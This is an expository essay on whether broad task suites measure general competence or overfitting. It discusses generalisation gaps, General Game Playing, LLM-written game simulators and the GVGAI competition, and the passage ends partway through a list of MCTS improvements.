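# Whether Broad Task Suites Produce General Competence or Overfitting to the Suite

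## What a task suite can show about generality

In artificial intelligence research, a task suite is a collection of tasks whose scores evaluators combine to judge one system. The tasks may be video games, exam questions, programming problems or scenarios that call for good behaviour. Suites became popular because single tasks had proved a poor guide to general competence. IBM's Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. Contests built around one video game also rewarded specialised systems. Togelius (2016), in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!*, recalls a car-racing competition whose early entrants used evolutionary algorithms to train a neural network to steer. A few years later, most of the best entries kept the car on the track with hand-written rules and used learning only to work out the track's shape. The engineering was clever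 but had little to do with general intelligence. Perez-Liebana, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on general video game playing, thinks that an agent good at one such contest would probably do no better than chance at another.

The natural remedy is to test on more tasks. If a system scores well on many different tasks, one might infer that it will also do well on tasks nobody tested. This inference generalizes from a sample, so it depends on whether the tested tasks resemble the untested ones and whether anyone prepared the system specifically for the tested ones.

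*Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues) uses the idea of a target distribution, the range of conditions in which a method is supposed to work. A program for hovering a helicopter, for example, should cope with winds it has not encountered before, but it does not need to play chess. Specialising to the target distribution is therefore harmless, but specialising to the evaluation at the expense of the target distribution is a problem. Overfitting to a suite then means improving on the suite's tasks without improving on comparable tasks outside it.

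### Four things that can be new

"Tasks that nobody tested" includes many kinds of tasks. In an invented video game called Ferry, for example, the player steers a boat over a grid of water squares with the arrow keys, picks up passengers from islands, and wins by landing them all at a dock before the fuel runs out. Logs drift downstream at random and sink the boat if they touch it.

The mildest change is to the random events, so the map stays the same but the logs drift differently. An agent that memorised one winning sequence of key presses will now usually sink, while one that watches the logs will be fine.

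Moving the islands and the dock creates a held-out level, which is a new layout of a game whose rules the agent or its developers have already encountered. The log-watching agent may have learned to dodge logs along only one route, in which case it runs aground.

A held-out game must have rules that are new to both the agent and its developers. For example, a variant of Ferry could keep the same grid, keys and pictures, but make the passengers pirates who sink the boat and have the logs carry fuel. An agent that has mastered ten thousand maps of Ferry will head straight for the pirates. To do well, it has to learn during play what each object does.

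The last case is a new task family, meaning a group of tasks that share a format, interface or kind of rule. An agent might become good at unfamiliar grid games by bumping into every object once and watching what happens. That strategy would not work in a card game with hidden hands, played by typing, because there are no objects to bump into.

The milder tests are weaker evidence than they look. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that agents trained by trial and error from rewards could differ drastically when tested, even if they all had perfect training scores. The usual practice of adding randomness to the game did not reliably reveal this overfitting. New levels are a better test. In Procgen, a suite of games whose levels are generated by a program, the standard procedure is to train on 200 levels of a game and test on the full range. But Chollet (2019), in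 *On the Measure of Intelligence*, classes success on new levels as "local" generalisation, the ability to handle new samples of a known task. He adds that developers who have the level generator can produce as much practice material as they like.

The distinction between a new level and a new game is partly a matter of convention. A map on which the logs move twice as fast could be called either, and the mathematics does not distinguish them. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) represents each variant of a task by a "context", which may alter the starting position, the dynamics, the rewards and what the agent sees, but not the set of available actions. A claim that an agent handled "unseen" tasks therefore means little without a description of how they differed from the training tasks.

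### The generalisation gap

The usual measure of what fails to carry over is a subtraction:

generalisation gap = score on tasks used in development − score on held-out tasks

Suppose a trained agent and an agent that presses keys at random both play Ferry, with these invented results:

| Test | Trained agent wins | Gap | Random agent wins | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels used in development | 90% | – | 5% | – |
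| Same levels, new random events | 88% | 2 points | 5% | 0 |
| Held-out levels | 60% | 30 points | 5% | 0 |
| Held-out game (pirates) | 12% | 78 points | 5% | 0 |

The same agent has a gap of 2, 30 or 78 points, depending on what the tester changed. The random agent has no gap, so a small gap doesn't show that an agent is competent. Kirk and colleagues make this point and advise reporting the gap only alongside the held-out score.

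If the held-out tasks are harder than the development tasks, a drop in an agent's score can reflect both overfitting and the added difficulty. This matters especially for suites of games. Suppose a trained agent's win rate is 30 percentage points lower on held-out levels than on development levels, while people who had seen neither set won 95% on the development levels and 75% on the held-out ones. Then perhaps 20 of the agent's 30 points reflect harder levels, and only the other 10 are evidence of overfitting. If the held-out tasks are easier, they can hide overfitting completely.

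### Overfitting by the developer

In the textbook case, an agent overfits when its training fits the examples it saw so closely that it fails on others. Developer-side overfitting instead enters through people's choices of design, settings or version. Whiteson and colleagues give an extreme example from Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. A designer can write the best known solution into the program, which then outscores every program that has to learn one. They do not suppose that researchers cheat like this. The bias is usually unintentional, and it builds up as a designer tries one learning rate after another on a simulator that supplies unlimited data. The best of many versions also owes part of its score to luck.

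An experiment by Whiteson and colleagues shows how a designer's knowledge can stand in for an agent's ability. The learning method they studied divides up the range of its sensor readings, which requires knowing how wide that range is. On one familiar task, the designer can just look it up. The team built variants of three standard control tasks in which the readings were stretched, shifted and distorted unpredictably. They then compared a program that found the range for itself, a program with one fixed range wide enough for every variant, and a "cheater" given the right range each time. For each type of program, they tried 3,024 configurations on 25 variants and ran the best on 100 new ones. The self-adjusting program clearly beat the fixed one and roughly matched the cheater. Whiteson's team admits that it designed the comparison to favour adaptation, but on a single known task the adaptive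 program would have had no advantage.

Chollet makes the same distinction with two terms. System-centric generalisation is handling situations the system has not met. Developer-aware generalisation is handling situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. The second is much harder to test, because a developer who has read the tasks can solve them and put the solution into the program. Roughly this happened in the 1960s with a program called ANALOGY, whose success on geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests reflected its programmer's intelligence rather than its own.

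Research communities can overfit in this way without any one team misbehaving. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) raises this suspicion about SMAC, a popular benchmark for teams of cooperating agents, because so many papers use the same maps. The obvious protection is to keep the tasks secret, but that requires a neutral party to hold them, which is manageable for a single contest and difficult over years of comparisons.

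### General methods, general agents and planners

A "general system" can mean either a general method or a general agent. A general method is one learning procedure that developers can train separately on many tasks. A general agent is one finished system that handles many tasks, including new ones, without being rebuilt. DeepMind's Atari results were evidence for a general method. Togelius notes that the company's program learned each game by playing it millions of times. Perez-Liebana adds that in most work of this kind, an algorithm that moves to a second game has to train again and loses what it learned about the first.

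Testing whether a training method is general requires training it from scratch on new games, without adjusting its settings for each one. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the restriction on settings by judging each algorithm on the single group of settings that works best across all the environments. Testing whether a trained agent is general requires running it on new games without retraining.

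Some agents play new games without any training because they plan with a forward model, a simulator that takes the current state of the game and a legal action and returns the next state. This lets the agent try actions and see their results before choosing one.

The commonest planning method in these contests is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which estimates the value of moves by simulating many continuations. It builds a tree of possible futures by repeating four steps:

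1. Selection: starting from the present position, follow moves already in the tree, preferring those that have done well so far, until reaching a position with something still untried.
2. Expansion: try a new move there in the simulator and add the resulting position to the tree.
3. Simulation: play on from that position, often with random moves, to the end of the game or a cut-off.
4. Backpropagation: credit the result to every position along the path.

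In Ferry, after a few thousand rounds, steering left might have led to a win in 20% of simulated games and steering up in 70%. The agent steers up, then starts planning its next move.

MCTS can work without knowledge of the particular game. It can also stop at any moment and give its best answer so far, as *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents* (2017) points out, and more time usually improves the answer. But it can take a lot of computing time. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), a study of human reasoning, approximated optimal play using MCTS with 10,000 rounds, a number chosen partly to keep each game under two days.

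A held-out game tests something different when the agent plans with a simulator. The simulator already includes the new rules, so a planner can avoid the pirates without learning anything. It steers elsewhere because the boat sinks in simulation. Without the simulator, the same planner cannot play even the original Ferry.

### Rank, average and worst case

The way evaluators combine a suite's scores can determine which agent looks more general. Suppose agent A scores 100, 100, 90 and 0 on four games, and agent B scores 70 on each. A has the higher average, 72.5 against 70, and beats B on three of the four games, but B has a much higher worst-case score, 70 against 0.

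A rank depends on the other entrants. An agent that wins 30% of its games comes first if its rivals win 20%, so winning a contest is not evidence of competence by itself. An average estimates how well a system would do on another task drawn in the same way as the suite's, but only if points are comparable across tasks, and often they are not. If the fourth game were scored out of 1,000 instead of 100, B's average would jump to 227.5 while A's would stay the same. Whiteson and colleagues suggest counting head-to-head wins when tasks differ this much. When they pooled their three control tasks, the program with the best average was significantly worse, head to head, than the one picked by pairwise comparison.

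A worst-case score reveals the gap in A's record, but a single impossible game would reduce every system's score to zero. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) proposes a more forgiving approach that takes difficulty into account. A pocket calculator that fails on numbers too long for its display still counts as general at multiplication, but one that could multiply only even numbers would not. On this view, a general system handles nearly everything up to some level of difficulty, while failures scattered among the easy tasks indicate a specialist.

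### Two accounts of generality

The average has a grander theoretical relative. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and boiled them down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then made the range as wide as they could, by admitting every environment that a computer can simulate and that pays out a total reward of at most 1. The agent's universal intelligence is

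Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, the sum runs over all such environments μ, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in each. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. There are infinitely many environments, so equal weights are impossible, and Legg and Hutter let simplicity decide. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Their reason is Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence: an agent that reasons this way ought, on average, to gain by it.

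Deep Blue scores very badly on this measure because chess is a single, fairly complex environment with a small weight, and the machine gets almost no reward in any other. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions led to reward would score higher.

Υ is uncomputable because K is. Any real test uses a finite sample of environments, and a suite of games is an odd sample because Υ gives most of its weight to environments far simpler than a video game. Togelius uses the definition to argue for testing on many games but leaves out the weighting. Legg and Hutter see the danger in treating a sample of tests as the definition of intelligence, and they draw a comparison with randomness. If a fixed list of tests defined randomness, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all.

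Chollet objects that high skill, even on many tasks, may show only the resources put into achieving it. A program that stores good responses to an enormous number of situations and looks up the nearest match could "solve" any video game for which unlimited data is available, yet barely generalise. His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the strategy game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of the public gaining access to it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

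He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Schematically, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the total is an average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much one values each. Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that the training material and the system's starting state leave unexplained. Priors measure how much of a solution the system contained before it began, and experience measures the relevant new information it took in along the way. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task of the same difficulty, and both start with priors of 0.1. If one needed experience of 0.2 and the other 0.8, the first scores three times as high (the denominators are 0.3 and 0.9). These quantities also rest on program length, so in practice they guide the design of tests more than they produce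 numbers.

The two accounts also disagree about scope. Legg and Hutter want one scale for every possible agent. Chollet thinks generality is meaningful only relative to a range of tasks, and he uses the human range. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions his definition. It accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it.

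For judging suites, the disagreement matters most when a system with vast prior training performs well on every task it is given. By Legg and Hutter's measure the system is very capable, since the formula ignores where the skill came from. Chollet would discount the result for whatever knowledge and skill the system already had. Someone who only wants to know whether the system will manage next week's work can use Legg and Hutter's measure, as long as that work resembles the tasks in the suite. If the work is different, the discount starts to matter, because stored solutions are no longer enough and the system has to learn.

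## General Game Playing: board games whose rules arrive at the start of play

In general game playing, a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game and has to play it without human help. Jacques Pitrat wrote about such a program for chess-like games in 1968, but Barney Pell, then at Cambridge, made the clearest case for using unfamiliar games as a test. Pell (1992) complained in *METAGAME* that a program's wins at chess may show only that its programmer has analysed chess well.

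He made the point with a thought experiment. A researcher will soon get the rules of some game, has a fixed time to write a program for it, and earns money for every win against strong players. Experts on computer games could tell the researcher to use the best chess program if the game is chess. For another game, they could suggest searching ahead as fast as possible, but the researcher would first have to work out what makes a position good. They could also suggest letting the program learn, but the researcher would first have to find an expert for it to learn from. In each case, a person does most of the analysis.

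Pell's remedy, Metagame, was a tournament on new games from a known class. He suggested giving each program 24 hours to study the rules, 20 minutes to play each game and 3 minutes to reflect between games. A public program would generate the games, because human designers are inventive and could keep changing what entrants had to prepare for. *METAGAME in symmetric chess-like games* describes a generator that varies the board size, the complexity of the pieces and how they move. Like the level generators Chollet warned about, a public generator gives developers unlimited practice material, but Pell hoped that a varied enough class would stop them from analysing every possible game in advance.

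Pell (1993), in *Strategy generation and evaluation for meta-game playing*, presents his own competition entrant, Metagamer. Metagamer turned a game's rules into an evaluation function, which scores a position without playing it out, and passed the function to an ordinary search program. Among other things, it estimated each piece's value, and its estimates resembled those of human experts. Pell found that this knowledge helped even in games he had not known before the competition.

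### A match at the Stanford competition

Michael Genesereth's group at Stanford University started an annual competition in 2005 that ran until 2016. It covered any finite game without chance or hidden information, a much wider class than Pell's. Entrants might have to play checkers on a cylindrical board, or tic-tac-toe on several boards at once.

The rules came in the Game Description Language (GDL), which states them as logical facts and conditions. Here is part of an invented game in which Ann and Bob take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of five, and whoever takes the last stone wins:

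```
(role ann)
(role bob)
(init (pile 5))
(init (turn ann))
(minus 5 1 4)
(minus 5 2 3)

(<= (legal ?p (take ?k))
    (true (turn ?p))
    (true (pile ?n))
    (minus ?n ?k ?left))

(<= (next (pile ?left))
    (does ?p (take ?k))
    (true (pile ?n))
    (minus ?n ?k ?left))

(<= terminal (true (pile 0)))
(<= (goal ann 100) (true (pile 0)) (true (turn bob)))
```

The arrow means "if", and words that start with a question mark are variables. The "legal" rule lets a player take ?k stones if it is that player's turn and the subtraction is possible. GDL has no arithmetic, so the description must include the whole subtraction table (two entries appear here). The "next" rule gives the size of the pile after a move. The game ends when the pile is empty, and Ann scores 100 if it would then be Bob's turn, since that means she took the last stone. A full description also needs rules for passing the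 turn and for the player who is waiting.

The words "pile" and "take" give a person a good idea of what is happening in a game, but to a program they are arbitrary symbols. Świechowski, Park and colleagues (2015) note in *Recent Advances in General Game Playing* that a GDL description contains no clues about what kind of objects make up a position.

A match began when a central program, the game manager, sent the players the rules. They had some preparation time, in which they could translate the rules into a faster form and begin searching. Each player then submitted its moves within a time limit, and the manager checked them and reported them to everyone until the game ended. The time limits were far shorter than Pell's. *Experimental Studies in General Game Playing* (Kowalski and Szykuła, 2020) mentions 15 to 30 seconds for some games, and entrants usually answered a few seconds early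 in case the network was slow.

Usually 10 to 18 programs took part. The preliminaries could include single-player puzzles and games for several players, but the finals used only two-player games, so the champion was decided on a narrower set of games than the full competition included.

Nobody can write a specialised program in the seconds before a match, but the games themselves may not be new. According to *(Who ate all the pies?)* (2014), a post on the blog of that year's champion program, many of the 2014 games favoured one side so heavily that the programs split the first two matches, swapping sides between them, and the third match decided the result. The third match usually used a game that programs did not play on Tiltyard, a public server, so there were no statistics for it. This implies that some of the other championship games had been on Tiltyard, where any developer could have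 studied them.

### From evaluation functions to simulated games

The first two champions, Cluneplayer (2005) and Fluxplayer (2006), took Metagamer's approach and built an evaluation function from the rules. Such functions typically measured mobility (the number of moves a player has) and how close the position was to meeting the conditions for winning. These measures can mislead. In the stone game, a player who faces three stones, or any multiple of three, loses against good play, even though a smaller pile looks closer to victory.

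CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won the competition in 2007, 2008 and 2012 with MCTS, which estimates how good moves are by simulating games. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) dates the method to 2006 and recalls that it upset researchers who had grown up with minimax, which tries every move, whereas MCTS deliberately skips some. Yet MCTS played Go much better. It also suited the competition, because a program can use the GDL description alone to simulate a game to the end and read off the score, so it needs no evaluation function.

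CadiaPlayer's developers then looked for ways to make the simulations less random. One addition kept a running average of each move's results, regardless of position, and favoured moves that had done well. Another, borrowed from Go, also credited a move when it was played later in a simulation. It helped in eight of nine test games, all but Skirmish. A third checked whether a game's rules described the board and pieces in the way GDL games usually do, and learned piece values if they did. This is sensible, but it relies on a habit of the people who wrote the suite and would fail on a game written in an unusual style.

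Ary, from Paris 8 University, also used MCTS and won in 2009 and 2010. Its developers studied how to share the simulations among several computers. TurboTurtle (2011 and 2013), Sancho (2014) and Galvanise (2015) gained a lot from converting the rules into a network of true-or-false values that a computer can update quickly, which let them simulate more games per second. WoodStock, the last champion, used constraint programming, treating the rules as a set of constraints to satisfy.

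### How well the champions played

These programs could play unfamiliar games legally, and often competently. Świechowski and colleagues report in their 2015 survey that newer programs easily beat older ones. Programs also played against people after the tournament, and up to the time of the survey they had won every year except the first.

Kowalski and Szykuła describe an experiment in which two general players, one of them Sancho, lost to a simple program built for chess-like games. The simple program used minimax with a learned evaluation function. It won easily in multiple tests because it was designed for games with a board and pieces and could work out the pieces' values, while the general players had only logical symbols. The programs ran on different hardware, so the margins mean little. Pell had asked whether brute force would still beat knowledge once the games were unfamiliar.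 In the competition, a refined form of brute force usually did, but in this experiment it lost to a program whose built-in knowledge covered only the family of games.

*Regular Games* (Miernik, Szykuła and colleagues, 2026) gives slow logical reasoning and long game descriptions as reasons why GDL lost popularity. In Kowalski and Szykuła's measurements, a fast GDL engine simulated 45 games of chess per second, but only four of Amazons, a game in which the first player has over 2,000 possible moves. At that rate, thirty seconds would allow 120 simulations of Amazons, too few to try each opening move even once.

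The players also retained little from one game to the next. They were general agents in the sense used earlier, since one finished program handled every game. But a GDL description does not name the game, so a program had no simple way to recognise one it had played before, and Świechowski and colleagues still listed transfer between games as an open challenge.

### Results that were hard to compare

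It is difficult to say how much of the progress came from better methods. Kowalski and Szykuła reviewed nearly fifteen years of experiments and found almost no direct comparisons between systems. Many developers kept their code private, and the public programs were so complicated that other teams rarely got them running. Entrants could use any hardware, so a laptop sometimes competed against a cluster of computers. Each team also chose its own test games, and tic-tac-toe, one of the least informative games available, was the only one that studies of rule-processing speed commonly shared.

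Szykuła, Kowalski and their colleagues tried to reproduce a comparison between two later game languages, Ludii and Regular Boardgames (which Szykuła and Kowalski helped to create). They found that only 5 of 14 games with the same name had fully equivalent rules in both languages. For the mill game, Ludii was almost ten times faster in the original comparison. In the new test, Regular Boardgames was about four times faster, though the rules still differed. A later update of the original comparison mostly agreed with the new results.

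Winning the Stanford competition therefore shows that a program was better than that year's rivals, on that year's games and with whatever computers the teams brought. Organisers of a video game competition that started in 2014 removed the differences between teams' computers by running all the entries themselves.

### Language models that write the simulator

Recent work gives the rules in English instead of GDL. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the rules along with records of five games and write a simulator in Python. The system turns the records into tests that check whether the code, given a recorded position and move, produces the position that followed. It sends failures back to the language model with the error message until the code passes every test or the budget runs out. MCTS then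 uses the finished simulator to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations for each.

The team tried ten games. Five had no hidden information: tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, backgammon and new generalised versions of tic-tac-toe and chess. The other five had hidden information: Leduc poker (a tiny form of poker), a bargaining game, gin rummy, and two new games called Quadranto and Hand of War. In the first group, the simulators were accurate and the agent played about as well as a planner with the true rules. It also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in all five games. In the second group, the agent matched or beat Gemini in every game except Hand of War.

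Complicated rules seem to have caused more trouble than new ones, at least in writing the simulator. Quadranto, a new game, took about six calls to the language model, and the code passed every transition test on fresh games. Gin rummy is an old game with scoring in several stages, and after 500 calls its code still failed more than a fifth of the tests on fresh games. The agent did no worse than Gemini at gin rummy, but only because Gemini played it very badly.

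The four new games are weaker evidence of generality than a secret contest would be. They were new to the language model but not fully held out, because the researchers who designed the system also invented them. Two are variants of famous games.

The tests that decide when a simulator is finished come from random play, in which some important situations hardly ever arise. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduced the advantage over direct play on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, but found that a perfect score on random games does not guarantee a simulator good enough to win with. Code can pass every test and still get a rare rule wrong, and a planner that relies on it will then plan for a slightly different game.

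### Search methods evolved on fifty games

An overlapping team at Google DeepMind worked on the search method itself in September 2026. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) split a player into a search procedure, which is the same for every game, and game knowledge, such as an evaluation function, which a language model writes separately for each game. Gemini 3.5 Flash repeatedly edited the code of both parts, and the system kept the versions that did well.

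The separation matters because a poor search procedure can look good if it has an excellent evaluation function. The researchers therefore scored each new procedure by how much it improved on PUCT, a standard form of MCTS, when both had the same game knowledge. They used 50 training games and repeated the whole process five times.

They then compared the evolved procedures with 15 established kinds of MCTS, allowing 50 milliseconds per move. Three tests covered the training games, 19 held-out games (including Amazons, Hanabi and Skat) and 360 games that their system synthesised from written rules. A fourth test used 17 games in which trained neural networks supplied the knowledge. The table gives the share of games in which the evolved procedures ranked above three of their rivals, averaged over the five runs. Score-bounded MCTS keeps track of the best and worst results still possible, and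 SA-MCTS-4P adjusts four of its own settings during play.

| Rival | Training games | Held-out games | Synthesised games | Neural-network games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUCT | 65.2% | 62.2% | 70.4% | 52.9% |
| Score-bounded MCTS | 58.7% | 52.4% | 63.9% | 58.9% |
| SA-MCTS-4P | 69.6% | 71.9% | 56.6% | 68.2% |

I would expect a procedure that had merely overfitted the 50 games to fall to around 50% or below on the others.

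That did not happen. Against PUCT, the gap between training and held-out games is only 3 points, and the lead grew on the synthesised games. Part of that growth may come from PUCT playing worse, since the researchers had tuned every rival on the same 50 training games and PUCT's overall rating fell on the synthesised ones. The lead over score-bounded MCTS on held-out games is within the margin of error, as is the lead over PUCT with neural networks.

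Li and colleagues also single out one evolved procedure that came first in all four tests. They picked it from the five runs because it ranked consistently, so some of its record may be luck, and the averages are more reliable.

The search procedure transferred to the held-out games. For each one, a language model wrote new evaluation functions from the rules, a tournament selected the best, and all 16 methods used it. Every method also had a working simulator. The result is good evidence that the search procedure is general, but much weaker evidence about whether one finished agent can learn a new game alone.

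Game knowledge evolved against particular opponents could even do harm. In Leduc poker, the researchers measured how much each player could lose to a perfect adversary. Adding the evolved method for guessing hidden cards raised that loss from 0.91 to 1.21. The method tries to infer an opponent's cards from their actions, so bluffing can mislead it.

Specialist programs still play far better than general ones. Li and colleagues tested their evolved players against dedicated engines in ten classic board and card games, and the engines won nearly every game at medium and top settings. Against the engines' easiest settings, the evolved players scored 32–41% in Othello, at most 10% in Go on a small board and at most 7% in chess. The researchers conclude that better search improves the knowledge a player has of a game but cannot make up for missing knowledge.

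## The GVGAI planning competition: secret video games with a simulator supplied

The General Video Game AI (GVGAI) competition, which began in 2014, tested programs on unfamiliar arcade games and puzzles. *General Video Game AI*, a 2018 survey by Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, explains that the organisers kept the games secret to prevent the specialisation seen in single-game contests. Teams submitted their agents, and the organisers then ran them on a new set of games. The oldest and most popular track, single-player planning, gave every agent a forward model, which is a simulator of the game, but a later track did not provide one.

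### Hidden rules and a free simulator

The organisers write the games in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), which uses one text file for the rules and another for each level. Here is a cut-down version of Ferry in which the player only has to pick up every passenger:

```
BasicGame
  SpriteSet
    wall      > Immovable
    log       > RandomNPC
    passenger > Immovable
    boat      > MovingAvatar
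  InteractionSet
    boat wall      > stepBack
    log wall       > stepBack
    boat log       > killSprite
    passenger boat > killSprite scoreChange=1
  TerminationSet
    SpriteCounter stype=boat      limit=0 win=False
    SpriteCounter stype=passenger limit=0 win=True
  LevelMapping
    w > wall
    L > log
    P > passenger
    A > boat
```

And here is a level:

```
wwwwwwww
wA..L.Pw
w..L...w
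wP....Lw
wwwwwwww
```

The sprite set lists the kinds of object and how each one behaves. The interaction set gives the result of each collision. "killSprite" removes the first object named, so a boat disappears when it touches a log. A passenger who touches the boat also disappears, and the player gains a point. The termination set gives the conditions for winning and losing, and the mapping shows what each letter in the level file stands for. Editing the level file makes a new level, and changing a line or two of the interaction set can make a new game. By 2018 there were 120 single-player games.

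Agents have no access to these files. At each step they receive the score, the player's position and possessions, the positions of the other objects and a history of collisions. Each kind of object is identified only by a number, but the framework also sorts objects into broad categories, such as moving characters, portals and collectible items. An agent has at most six actions: four directions, a "use" button and doing nothing.

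Each agent has one second to prepare at the start and 40 milliseconds for each move, including the time it spends simulating. An agent that takes between 40 and 50 milliseconds loses its turn, and one that takes longer is disqualified from the competition.

As in the pirate version of Ferry, the simulator lets an agent avoid dangers without knowing the rules. When a game involves chance, the simulator shows only one possible outcome, so a log may drift one way in the simulation and the other way in the real game. But the agent has much more trouble finding out how to win if winning takes more moves than it can simulate in 40 milliseconds.

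The games came in sets of ten, and each game had five levels. Anyone could study and practise on the public sets. Before the deadline, teams could also submit an agent and see how it ranked on a secret validation set, without learning the games' names. A different secret set, the test set, decided the final result. Two secret sets are better than one, because a developer who submits twenty versions and keeps the highest-ranked one has fitted the validation games without seeing them.

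The test therefore used held-out games, but all from one task family, with the same grid, the same few actions and the same interface. In the two-player track, the organisers even gave every set of games the same mix of scoring systems and ways to end a game (Gaina, Couëtoux and colleagues, 2017, *The 2016 Two-Player GVGAI Competition*).

### How to win the contest while losing most games

The organisers ranked the agents separately on each game, first by how often they won, then by score, then by time taken. The top ten received 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 points, as in Formula 1, and the agent with the most points across the ten games won the contest.

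Suppose three agents enter, with these invented win rates:

| Agent | Games 1–4 | Games 5–10 | Average win rate | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 30% | 4 × 18 + 6 × 25 = 222 |
| B | 100% | 20% | 52% | 4 × 25 + 6 × 18 = 208 |
| C | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10 × 15 = 150 |

Agent A wins the contest even though it loses 70% of the time and B wins far more often. B gains only seven points on A in each of the first four games, despite a perfect record there, and loses seven in each of the other six, where it is slightly worse.

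Smaller reversals do happen. *Ensemble Decision Systems for General Video Game Playing* (Anderson, Rodgers and colleagues, 2019) used the same points to rank 12 agents on 28 games. An agent that won 42.9% of its plays finished two points ahead of one that won 45.5%. Gaina and colleagues also warn that a difference in points may not be statistically significant.

The real champions did better than agent A. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Samothrakis and colleagues, 2016), a short summary of the first two years, reports that they won about half of their games on average. The 2018 survey reports that even the best agents rarely exceeded roughly 50% on a competition set.

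Half is a low win rate for a champion, but it is not evidence of overfitting without the same agents' results on the public games. The agents had clearly learned or inherited something that carried over to new games, since an agent that pressed keys at random won only 9% of its plays in the 28-game experiment. The games were hard for these methods. Variants of two standard planners, MCTS and one that evolves sequences of moves, struggled to exceed a 25% win rate across all the games in the framework.

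### YOLOBOT

These agents won the single-player planning contests up to 2018:

| Contest | Winner | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | OLETS | Tree search related to MCTS |
| 2015, first | YOLOBOT | Switches between two search methods |
| 2015, second | Return42 | Switches between route-finding and random walks |
| 2015, third | YBCriber | Search that discards states with nothing new in them |
| 2016, first | YOLOBOT | As before |
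| 2016, second | MaastCTS2 | MCTS with many additions |
| 2017 | YOLOBOT | As before |
| 2018 | YOLOBOT | As before |

Nobody wins four of eight contests, each on new games, by memorising public ones. YOLOBOT works roughly as follows:

1. It begins with best-first search. It simulates moves from the current state, keeps a list of the states it reaches and repeatedly continues from the one that a scoring rule rates as most promising.
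2. As long as the game looks deterministic, meaning that the same action always has the same result, it can spread the search over several turns. A plan made now will still work later.
3. If it finds an optimal solution, it carries out the moves.
4. If the game turns out to involve chance, or the search runs past a time limit, it switches to MCTS. Its version starts with estimates of which moves are good, makes the simulations less random and abandons bad lines early.

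In Ferry, the logs drift at random, so YOLOBOT would soon switch to MCTS. In a puzzle about pushing crates onto marked squares, it would keep looking for a complete solution.

The switch relies on the sensible general principle that long plans are worth making only when the future is predictable, but also on the competition's simulator, which is exactly right whenever a game has no random events. The 2018 survey by Perez-Liebana and colleagues describes an experiment that tested the 2014 and 2015 winners with a simulator that gave wrong answers, with moves that the game did not carry out, and with penalties for certain actions. The framework's simple sample agents rose to the top of the rankings, and the stronger agents fell. YOLOBOT and Return42 handled the noise very badly, probably because one wrong prediction can ruin a long plan. MCTS, which replans at every step, did much better.

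YOLOBOT also did poorly in the track without a simulator. Its success therefore transferred to new games but depended on the simulator that the framework supplied. Whether this counts as overfitting depends on the target distribution. The dependence does not matter if the goal is to play VGDL games with an exact simulator, but it does if the goal is an agent for video games in general, because most video games do not come with a simulator that an agent can copy and run at will.

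### Thirty times more computing time

In 2016, Nelson tested whether the short time limit of forty milliseconds explained the low win rates by giving MCTS up to 30 times its usual budget. According to the survey by Perez-Liebana and colleagues, performance rose only marginally. The improvement came from losing less often rather than winning more, presumably because the agent survived until time ran out.

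This makes sense given how the sample MCTS agent works. It simulates ten random moves and evaluates the result by the score and whether it has won. If the score does not change until the player reaches a distant exit, nearly all the simulations receive the same value, so running 30 times as many mostly produces more ties.

The game CamelRace shows the problem well. The player only has to reach the finish line before the other camels. In the experiment by Anderson and colleagues, OLETS won 21 of 150 races, while one of the simplest agents in the framework, which looks a single move ahead, won 120. The simple agent prefers moves that bring it closer to the nearest portal, and the framework classes the finish line as a portal. It won on four of the five levels and got stuck behind a wall on the fifth.

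The simple agent won because its developers had built in a guess about how VGDL games tend to work. On the wall level, that guess was wrong and the agent had no alternative. Much of GVGAI research consisted of adding better guesses of this kind.

### Improvements that helped only some games

Many researchers tried to improve MCTS, and some succeeded. The additions behind MaastCTS2 raised the sample agent's average win rate by 17 percentage points over 60 games. More often, an addition helped in some games and did nothing or did harm in others. The survey gives several examples:

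- Grouping moves into longer "options", each with its own goal, let MCTS look further ahead. The new version beat ordinary MCTS on small levels or those with few objects, but lost to it on large ones.
- Repeating each action for several steps made MCTS worse on average in games with realistic physics. In a few of those games, however, MCTS lost every time without it.
- YBCriber's search for new situations beat MCTS in many games but did less well in puzzles. A more thorough version, which looks for new pairs of facts instead of single ones, worked better there.

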